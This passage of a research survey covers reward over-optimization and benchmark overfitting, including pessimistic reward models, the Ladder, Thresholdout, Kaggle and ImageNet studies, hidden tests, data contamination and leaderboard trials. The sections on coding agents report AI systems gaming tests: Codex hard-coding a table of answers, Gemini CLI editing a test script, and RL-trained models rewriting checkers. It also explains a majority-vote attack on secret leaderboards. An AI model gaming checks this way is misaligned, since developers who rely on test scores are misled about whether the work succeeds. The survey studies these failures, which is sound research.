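Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05. Of ten answers, eight score 0.4, one scores 0.7 and one scores 1. The threshold is then 0.6, because the top two scores exceed it by 0.4 and 0.1, which averages 0.05 over the ten answers. The method would return the top answer 80% of the time and the second-best 20% of the time. Drawing 10,000 answers in the same proportions would give the same threshold and the same probabilities for each score.

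This is why a larger n does so little damage. As with a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, no answer can become more than 21 times as likely as before. If the policy gives a badly overrated answer once in 10,000 draws, the method returns it at most about 0.2% of the time. Best-of-10,000 would return it 63% of the time if it had the highest score.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MATH and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions, using four reward models with 1.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly sampled from them. The table compares the method at its best β with best-of-n on GSM8K, both with n = 8,192. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the policy.

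| Policy | Weakest reward model: best-of-n | Weakest: pessimistic | Strongest reward model: best-of-n | Strongest: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n had become worse than not selecting at all, while the pessimistic method kept a small gain. With the strongest, pessimism had little to protect against. On a GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined, this reward model gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so drawing more answers could only help. Pessimism then lowered accuracy, with about 6% fewer correct answers for Mistral-7B.

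Best-of-n with a well-chosen n did about as well as the pessimistic method. Huang and colleagues attribute this to grading answers as simply right or wrong. If a policy is right 10% of the time, the ideal policy makes every correct answer exactly ten times as likely, and best-of-n is close to optimal in that case. They expect a larger difference with finer grades, such as scores for the quality of a proof, but their one test on open-ended prompts was too small to separate the methods.

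Pessimistic scoring lets a developer choose n by the computing budget alone. In the experiments, accuracy fell less than under best-of-n for most values of β, but avoiding the fall entirely usually required tuning β, which again takes some knowledge of the true answers. The theory also allows a fall, because it guarantees only a minimum level of performance, and a method that starts above that minimum can still decline towards it.

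### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A third approach is to build the caution into the reward model before anyone optimizes against it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, set this up as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy to get a high reward, and the other adjusts the reward model to keep that reward low. The second player minimizes

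(average reward of the policy's answers − average reward of reference answers) + β × (error in predicting the human comparisons).

The last term keeps the reward model from marking everything down. Suppose the model gives high scores to summaries that repeat the same keywords, and people never compared summaries of that kind. Lowering those scores doesn't increase its prediction error. But if it marks down summaries like the ones people preferred, it starts to mispredict their choices.

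Games of this kind are often unstable because both players keep changing. Xu and colleagues avoid this by making the first player a best-of-n sampler. The sampler that selects by a given reward model scores highest under that model among all best-of-n samplers, so the first player's best move is always known and only the reward model needs training. In each round, the reward model selects the highest-scoring answers from 64 per prompt, and a training step lowers their scores relative to the reference answers while preserving the model's fit to the comparisons.

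They applied this to summaries of Reddit posts. All the models had 1 billion parameters except the judge, which was a larger language model. The table shows how often the judge preferred the selected summary to one written by a person.

| n | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

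At the same optimization pressure (n = 64), the pessimistic model had a win rate of 39.2%, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. This does not show that pessimism delays the decline caused by over-optimization, because the ordinary model was still improving at n = 128. By then the pessimistic model's advantage had shrunk to less than 3 points, from almost 10 at a smaller n.

Reinforcement learning provides stronger evidence. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues trained policies with and without one.

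| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, but the one trained on the pessimistic model did not. The latter moved about ten times as far from its starting point as the penalized policies, which stayed within 12 nats, so a large distance from the starting policy does not always mean that training has gone wrong. Combining the penalty with the pessimistic model was too cautious and lowered the win rate.

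The pessimistic model without a KL penalty beat the ordinary one with a penalty by only 0.6 points. The experiment shows that pessimistic training can replace the penalty on this task, but it hardly shows that pessimistic training is better. In a second test, the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the usual method with a KL penalty. The same model supplied both the training labels and the final scores in this test, so the test did not include any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

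### Outliers and calibrated intervals

Some researchers have changed the reward model itself so that it indicates when its score is unreliable.

Miao and colleagues train the reward model to compress each answer into a short internal representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. In four policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found that answers GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay far from the starting policy's typical answers in this representation. Their penalty is based on distance in the same representation. They can also track the share of outliers during training and stop when it rises.

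GPT-4 also compared the resulting policies. For Llama 2, adding the distance penalty to the new reward model made little difference on prompts about helpfulness, where the penalized policy won 28% of comparisons and lost 24%. On prompts about harmlessness, it won 39% and lost 16%. A KL penalty on the same reward model restricted helpfulness much more, and the policy with the distance penalty beat that version by 57% to 13%.

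Miao and colleagues also compared their method with an ensemble that used its members' minimum score. Their Llama 2 policy won 44% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 18% without the distance penalty. Adding the penalty changed these figures only to 46% and 17%, so almost all of the advantage came from the better reward model. They did not see hacked answers stand out in ordinary reward models. Yu and colleagues did get a useful warning from an ordinary reward model's features, but they measured prediction error instead of distance and applied less optimization pressure.

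*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) has the reward model predict an interval for each answer's reward. The method calibrates the intervals on data held back from training, so that they contain the right value about as often as they should, and uses their width to measure uncertainty during reinforcement learning. This calibration is reliable for answers that resemble the held-back data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such answers, so a developer would have to recalibrate with fresh data to keep the intervals accurate.

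### How far the fall moved, and at what cost

These results can't be used to rank the methods. *RewardUQ* (2026) observes that most studies adopt one way of estimating uncertainty without systematically comparing it with others, and the tests also differ in how much optimization they applied. Best-of-512, the largest sample size in the test of caution, corresponds to about 5.2 nats of KL divergence, and best-of-8,192 to about 8. Xu and colleagues' unpenalized policy reached 114 nats, but that figure comes from reinforcement learning and isn't comparable with the other two.

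Most of the experiments also do not locate a new peak. Caution reduced the decline on all three benchmarks, rejection sampling kept accuracy from dropping below the policy's own level on GSM8K, and pessimistic training prevented a collapse at one level of optimization pressure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) provides a more direct test by steering a 7-billion-parameter policy away from answers unlike the reward model's training data. Measured against a gold model, this method avoided divergence at larger KL divergences, while most of the comparison methods did not.

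At low optimization pressure, pessimistic scoring reduced performance only slightly. With a suitable weight, it also raised peak performance. It takes roughly as much computing as scoring each answer a second time. Rejection sampling doesn't need an extra model, but it does need many answers. Xu and colleagues tried it with only 64 and got a low win rate, though they think this underestimates the method. Pessimistic training adds a training stage, but scoring afterward takes no more computing than before.

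The methods also rest on different assumptions about where the reward model goes wrong. Rejection sampling discourages all rare answers equally, which is safe but holds back good ones along with bad. Caution and the distance penalty are more selective, so they depend on bad answers looking unfamiliar to the reward model. A mistake that the policy often makes looks typical and escapes the penalty. Pessimistic training relies on the human comparisons to keep scores high for good answers, but the comparisons also preserve any bias in people's choices. If people tended to choose longer summaries, the reward model must keep rewarding length to predict those choices.

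## Secret tests and how each reported score leaks them

Pessimistic scoring makes a proxy more conservative, but the optimizer can still query it any number of times. Evaluators can instead keep part of the measurement secret. However, people usually want to know their scores, and every score reveals some information about the test.

### What an evaluator can hide

An evaluator can hide the test items, the scoring rule, or the fact that it is scoring at all. Exam candidates may know that the exam covers algebra without knowing the questions. In machine-learning contests, the questions are often public and only the answers are secret. When the scoring rule is hidden, those being evaluated know the tasks but not how much each one counts. This is more common with people and firms than with models. Mystery shoppers hide the fact that they are evaluating the business by posing as ordinary customers.

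Secrecy can keep the score on a test's items close to the score on fresh items of the same kind, but it can't make the test measure the right thing. Suppose the graders of a secret test prefer long answers. A developer who never sees the questions can still discover that long answers score well, and long answers would score just as well on new questions with the same graders. Below, we therefore treat accuracy on fresh items as the true goal.

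A secret test is very reliable if nobody has used it to choose the model. On 4,000 yes/no questions, a model's score has at least a 95% chance of being within 2.1 percentage points of its true accuracy. If someone tests 400 models chosen in advance, there is the same chance that all 400 scores are within 3.5 points. For a million models, the margin is only 4.7 points. The margin scales roughly as √(log k / n) for k models and n questions.

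This guarantee fails once developers use scores to guide their choices. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that a team that changes its model after seeing a score makes the model depend on the test data. (A holdout is data kept back from training for testing.) Scientists can avoid this problem by preregistration, which means fixing the whole analysis before looking at the data. Model developers can rarely do this, because they need feedback to decide what to try next.

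### A majority vote of random guesses

A contestant can get a good score on a secret test without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes/no answers and reports the score of every submission. The contestant then:

1. submits 400 lists of random guesses
2. flips every list that scored below half, changing each yes to no and each no to yes
3. takes a majority vote of the 400 lists on each question, and submits the result

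The vote scores about 60% on the secret test, but only 50% on fresh questions.

A single list's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, or 0.79 points for n = 4,000. After flipping, every list scores at least 50%, and the lists beat 50% by an average of about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.63 points. Each list therefore has a 50.63% chance of being right on any given test question.

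On each question, the right answer therefore leads by about 400 × 2 × 0.0063 = 5 votes on average, with a standard deviation of √400 = 20 votes. The average lead is a quarter of a standard deviation, so the right answer wins about 60% of the time.

With k lists, the average lead is 0.8·k/√n votes and its standard deviation is √k. The ratio is 0.8·√(k/n), and as long as it is small,

gain over 50% ≈ 0.32 · √(k/n).

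Four times as many submissions thus double the gain, until the score gets close to 100%. Simply keeping the best of the random lists gains far less:

| Random lists | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 55% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 69% | 50% |
| 6,400 | 53.0% | 84% | 50% |

The vote gains more than the best single list because it adds up small amounts of luck from every list. Rounding the reported scores does little to prevent this, because the contestant only needs to know whether each list scored above or below half.

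Blum and Hardt (2015) introduced this attack in *The Ladder*. Their version discards the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them, which lowers the score in the example from 60% to about 57%. In their experiment, the attack steadily raised the reported score on 4,000 secret answers, while the score on 8,000 other answers stayed near 50%.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, also called the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the contestant's previous best. It needs a step size η, for example one percentage point:

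1. Score the new submission on the secret test.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, report it and store it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

If the best score is 70%, submissions that score 40% and 70.6% both get the reply "70%", while one that scores 71.4% gets "71%".

The method works because it limits how many improvements it can report. With a step of one percentage point, there can be at most about 100 between 0% and 100%. The contestant learns only the timing and size of these improvements from the test, which takes roughly (1/η)·log(k/η) bits to record, where η is the step size and k is the number of submissions. This limits how many different models the contestant's strategy could produce, so the usual guarantee for models chosen in advance applies to all of them at once.

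A smaller step makes the reports more precise but allows more improvements, and so leaks more. With the best compromise, the error in the best reported score is at most of order

(log k / n)^(1/3).

The Ladder therefore sets no limit on the number of submissions. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this bound by only 26%, whereas √(k/n) grows 32-fold. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. With 400 submissions and 4,000 questions, the formula gives 11 points, ignoring constants, which is about as much as the majority vote gains without any defence.

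The Ladder does better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt also made a version without a preset step, which requires an improvement larger than the estimated random error of the difference between two submissions. Even without a required margin, only six or seven of 400 random lists would set a new record on average, so the attacker has few lists to combine. When Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to use only these records, the reported score was off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest random list.

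They also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a contest to predict photo quality, and the ranking of the top ten barely changed. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only two of the other nine submissions in the public top ten differed significantly from the leader, so the small differences that the Ladder suppresses were mostly noise.

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the Ladder and improved the error's dependence on test size from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), so halving the error takes 5.7 times as many questions instead of eight. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that lets contestants badly overfit the Ladder's leaderboard when the test is small.

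### The reusable holdout

The Ladder only keeps track of the best score. Researchers often want to ask other questions of their data, such as whether a particular symptom predicts a disease. For this purpose Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to the training data but can consult the holdout only through the algorithm, which handles each query as follows:

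1. Compute the quantity, for example a model's accuracy, on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, return the training value. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout value with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

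When the training and holdout values agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, since the training value was already known. Otherwise the analyst gets a useful correction, with noise added so that the answer doesn't depend much on any single holdout item. Researchers originally developed this property, called differential privacy, to protect personal data. Here it keeps the analyst from tailoring a model to individual holdout items, because the analyst can learn little about them.

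The number of queries can grow exponentially with the holdout's size n if there are fewer than roughly n² disagreements. Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can accurately answer every query beyond a limit of about n² queries when each may depend on earlier answers. Thresholdout and the Ladder avoid this limit by giving detailed answers only occasionally.

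Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 random variables and random yes/no labels, so there was no real pattern to find. They used 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 for the holdout. The analyst selected 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into one classifier, as the majority vote combined random lists. With an ordinary holdout, the reported accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was never off by much more than the four-point threshold. When 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The settings in these experiments were less strict than the proof requires, so the proof doesn't cover the results.

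### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The majority vote is a deliberate attack. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied how much overfitting happens in ordinary use, using 120 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test into a public and a private part without telling contestants which items are in which. Contestants see their public scores during the contest and their private scores only at the end, and the private scores decide who wins. If contestants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

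Each contest had at least 1,000 submissions, and one had more than 35,000. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was less than two points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, but their tests were unusual. One did not split its data randomly, another drew all its data from seven people, and the other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items.

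Leakage in a real contest can be far below the worst case. One speech-recognition contest received 24,263 submissions, and the public part of its test had only 3,171 items. If one contestant had submitted that many random lists to a yes/no test of this size, the majority vote would have scored almost 99%. In the actual contest, the top tenth of submissions did slightly better on the private part than on the public part.

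Some overfitting probably occurred. In the four largest contests, gaps too large to be chance were more common among the top submissions than among teams' first submissions. But even among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test, but some well-known tests are far smaller. By 2024, the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

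Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of tests makes machine learning more reliable. But their evidence comes from Kaggle, which limits how often contestants can submit. Contestants also had a good reason not to overfit, because only the private score counted in the end. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team that ignored this in a contest to detect the Higgs boson, adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team reached first place in the public ranking but fell to eighth in the private one.

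The private part stays secret only until Kaggle reveals the results. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) therefore recommends that organizers base the final ranking only on items that have never contributed to a reported score.

### A second ImageNet test

Academic benchmarks usually have no private test data to penalize overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. Programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories in ImageNet and tiny images into ten in CIFAR-10. Most researchers had tuned and tested their ImageNet models on the same images, whose correct labels were public. Recht and colleagues built new tests by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran old and new models on them.

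Every model did worse on the new tests. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. The rankings hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, though they should have lost the most if their gains had come from years of tuning to the old tests.

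Recht and colleagues think that the new images were harder. To build ImageNet, its makers had asked several online workers whether each photograph belonged to a category. Recht and colleagues did the same and made three tests from the same pool of photographs:

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who accepted a photograph | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
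| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most widely accepted | 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor choice moved the scores by 14 points, more than enough to account for the drop. The study doesn't rule out that overfitting lowered every model's score by the same amount, since that would leave the rankings unchanged. Kaggle's random splits are better evidence on this point because their public and private items come from the same source.

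### Why ordinary use did less damage

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. Researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best score learn little about individual test items.

Models also resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If they made their mistakes independently, the figure would be 62%. Similar models are right by chance on the same images, so testing many of them is like testing a smaller number of different ones. By the usual calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet and still expect every score to be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for similarity multiplies this number by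 four if they choose the models in advance. Having many categories also helps, because random guesses are then much less informative than on a yes/no test.

The most direct evidence comes from AI agents, because researchers can completely control the feedback they get. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, using scores on a hidden validation set. The agents tried up to several hundred models per task, but the models' validation scores stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout.

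In another set of runs, the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. They did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. A Ladder that gives one bit per submission would therefore barely reduce such agents' performance.

Bertran and colleagues attribute the lack of overfitting to the fact that good strategies can be described briefly. They had another agent summarize each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), then gave the summary and the training data to a new agent. The new agent's models came within 5% of the original performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can convey the choice of model and training method, but not the peculiarities of thousands of test items.

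The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the score "at all costs". In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation items. Fresh agents working from summaries of up to 128 tokens could not reproduce these gains. Using failure to reproduce as a sign of overfitting flagged all 38 cases and also flagged only 6 of the other 64. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

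Some automatic optimization is more harmful. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed many automated searches for the best training settings. Overfitting to the validation score was mild in about 70% of the runs but severe in about 10%.

### Tests that report many scores

Current language-model benchmarks often report a separate score for each of several tasks, which weakens the Ladder's protection. The Ladder protects a single ranking by revealing information about the secret test only when a submission sets a new record. When there are several tasks, a model can be the best at mathematics, at coding, or under some weighting of the two, so many more submissions count as records.

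Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, work out how large a test a benchmark needs if it must give an accurate best score under every possible weighting. For a fixed number of tasks, the necessary size grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But once the number of tasks reaches some multiple of log k, it grows with √k, so allowing 100 times as many submissions takes ten times as many test items.

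They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. Every submission was a router, a program that sends each prompt to one of two existing models, and these routers chose at random. As in Blum and Hardt's attack, the final router followed the majority vote of the successful ones. In one version, the benchmark reported a router's task scores only if no earlier submission had scored at least as well on every task. In the other, it reported only new records in the overall average.

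When submitters saw a score for each task, the final router ranked first on the reused test but not on held-out questions in 95% of trials. This fell to 49% when they saw only the average. The difference was largest on HELM Lite, where the rate was 99% with task scores and 1% with only the average. These attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Publishing only the average would reduce the leak, but users would no longer see which tasks each model does well.

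## Hidden tests for current language models and coding agents

A hidden test can also contain a different kind of question from the visible test, so it can catch work that does little beyond passing the visible one. This matters for coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs by themselves. They produce more code than developers can read, so developers often judge the code by whether it passes their tests.

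*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a correct program passes both sets of tests. SpecBench measures the gap between the two pass rates.

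Every agent's visible scores were near the maximum, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, for instance, had gaps of 43 to 48 points between the two. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size alone predicts the gap poorly (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, but all had some gap. The main agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed.

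Giving the agents more attempts to improve their programs did not close the gaps, and the largest often widened. An earlier version of the study found a clearer trend in 43 tasks that involved speeding up GPU code. The share of tasks where the code ran faster on the visible speed test but not inside a full training job rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100.

### Gaming or plain error

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but ordinary bugs can also produce a gap. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It passes 95% of the single-feature tests but only 81% of tests that combine four features (0.95⁴), a gap of 14 points without any gaming.

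In the one unmistakable case of gaming, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up the answers in this table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program selected the table because its visible score was higher.

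Such exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't exchange the information needed for queries that combine features. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate.

They also tried adding combined tests to the visible set, which helps to distinguish a lack of feedback from a lack of skill. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent seems to have lacked feedback there, although that task has only 11 hidden tests and each counts for about nine points. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, and on the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, which suggests that the agent didn't yet have the skill to do the work.

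A compiler that nobody had optimized for SpecBench shows a third possibility. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a standard suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The standard suite never checks for this. Half of SpecBench's 299 hidden compiler tests came from that same suite, so they weren't really hidden from this compiler. If it passed all of those, it passed only about two thirds of the others.

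All these cases are divergence for a developer who sees only the visible score, because that score overstates how well the program works. But the gap alone doesn't show whether the agent cheated, so someone has to read the code to find out.

### Shortcuts that pass the hidden tests too

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) did read the code, at least where something looked suspicious. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder that made cheating easy, because the agents could read and edit the test cases and the script that ran them. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

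Three commercial agents attempted the 145 problems whose test cases accepted every valid answer. Nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of these were honest attempts with flaws such as overlooking an unusual case or running too slowly. The other five relied on stored answers or on rules of thumb that don't solve the general problem.

Hidden tests also missed some shortcuts. Three of Claude Code's solutions used a rule of thumb and passed every test, including the hidden ones. A program can do this, for example, by always answering 0 for large inputs when 0 is usually right. The hidden cases came from the same collection as the visible ones and missed the same kinds of inputs. Hidden tests drawn this way catch memorized answers, but catching a shortcut that exploits a pattern in the whole collection requires new kinds of cases, such as SpecBench's combinations.

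A test of the finished program also cannot show how the agent behaved while producing it. Gemini CLI once altered the test script, even though its solution passed the original script.

Language models that read the submitted code detected shortcuts better than the hidden tests did. On these problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and, as far as human reviewers could tell, missed no shortcuts. But there were only 12 confirmed cases, and the reviewers checked only a few of the solutions that no method had flagged.

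### Detecting, selecting and training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden test only to detect divergence between reward and actual success on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it earned a reward if a test script accepted its answer. It could also rewrite the script. A separate check of the arithmetic, which never affected training, showed whether the model had solved the puzzle.

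Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. They then had the other six imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those solutions happened to involve cheating. Several of the six then learned to cheat, and one ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. The visible reward would have counted all of this cheating as success.

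In this puzzle, adding the hidden check to the reward would do no harm, because the check is exact. Hidden tests for real software, however, are incomplete, so training on them removes only the failures they detect. The developer can then no longer measure the failures that remain.

Using a hidden test to reject bad candidates falls between these two uses. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference with two ways to look for a French speaker. One is to ask passers-by to translate a phrase and take the first who can, which finds a French speaker. The other is to announce the phrase in advance and offer a million pounds for a translation, which finds whoever walks past first, because anyone can look up the answer.

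A simple calculation shows the same effect for programs. Suppose 20% of an agent's programs are sound, and 90% of sound programs and 10% of unsound ones pass a hidden test. A program that passes then has a 69% chance of being sound (0.18 / 0.26). If the developer discards each program that fails and has the agent write another in the same way, the chance stays at 69% however many attempts it takes. If the developer instead adjusts the agent after each failure, its unsound programs may become more likely to pass. If 90% of them pass, the chance falls back to 20%.

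A weak test helps little even when nobody trains on it. In the post's example, only 1% of candidates are good, and good candidates are twice as likely to pass as the rest, so a candidate that passes has only about a 2% chance of being good. If developers keep scoring new candidates in search of the best one, the scores also leak information about the test, as Blum and Hardt described.

Developers therefore have to decide which tests to use in training and which to keep hidden. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others in reserve. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with combined tests gave the agent some tests as feedback and kept a separate set for measurement.

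### Test items in the training data

A test may stop being hidden from a language model before anyone runs it, because developers train models on much of the public internet, including published benchmarks and their answers. Earlier evidence that training data included test questions was often indirect, such as a lower score on newly written questions of the same kind.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, used a more direct method. They gave a base model, which is trained only to predict text, a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out the next questions in the test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, along with any answer options and the official answer, and none of that text had been in the input. They ignored differences in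 capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

They tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of leaked questions for five of these.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
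| GPQA (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The WinoGrande figures probably don't indicate contamination, because the benchmark's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, and a model given one can produce the other. Chance is unlikely to explain the other results. ERNIE even reproduced a spelling mistake from HumanEval.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. The DeepSeek and Hy3 models lost at most about 1.5 points. The adjusted score isn't an estimate of ability, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.7%, which is the share of questions that hadn't leaked. The method can also miss leaks, since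 a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it.

Models may also learn the content of tests that they can't see while they work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents, Qin and colleagues looked for cases where a model stated a rule that only the hidden tests contain. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor Kimi K3 on one. In a task about writing four-part harmony, the newer model listed as instructions the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. This evidence is weaker than a model reciting whole pages of questions, because a model could guess some of these rules from convention and an automatic judge counted the cases.

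OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks in that coding benchmark.

Keeping questions off the web does not prevent every leak. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that when an evaluator queries a model through its maker's service, the questions pass through the maker's computers and may end up in later training data. Agents with web access may also find the questions and answers online during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination.

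### Private trials on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses prompts written by its visitors instead of a fixed set of questions. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into ratings. Developers can't train a model to memorize prompts that haven't been written yet. But they can keep the results of their trials on Arena private until they decide what to release.

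*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best is running best-of-n on the leaderboard. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

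Arena objected in *Our response* that the two ratings of the identical model lay within each other's margins of error. That is true, but selecting the highest-rated entry exploits this random error. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical entries would be rated about 14 points too high. Arena estimates about 11 points for 50 entries and adds that the excess disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger gains, but Arena points out that these depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

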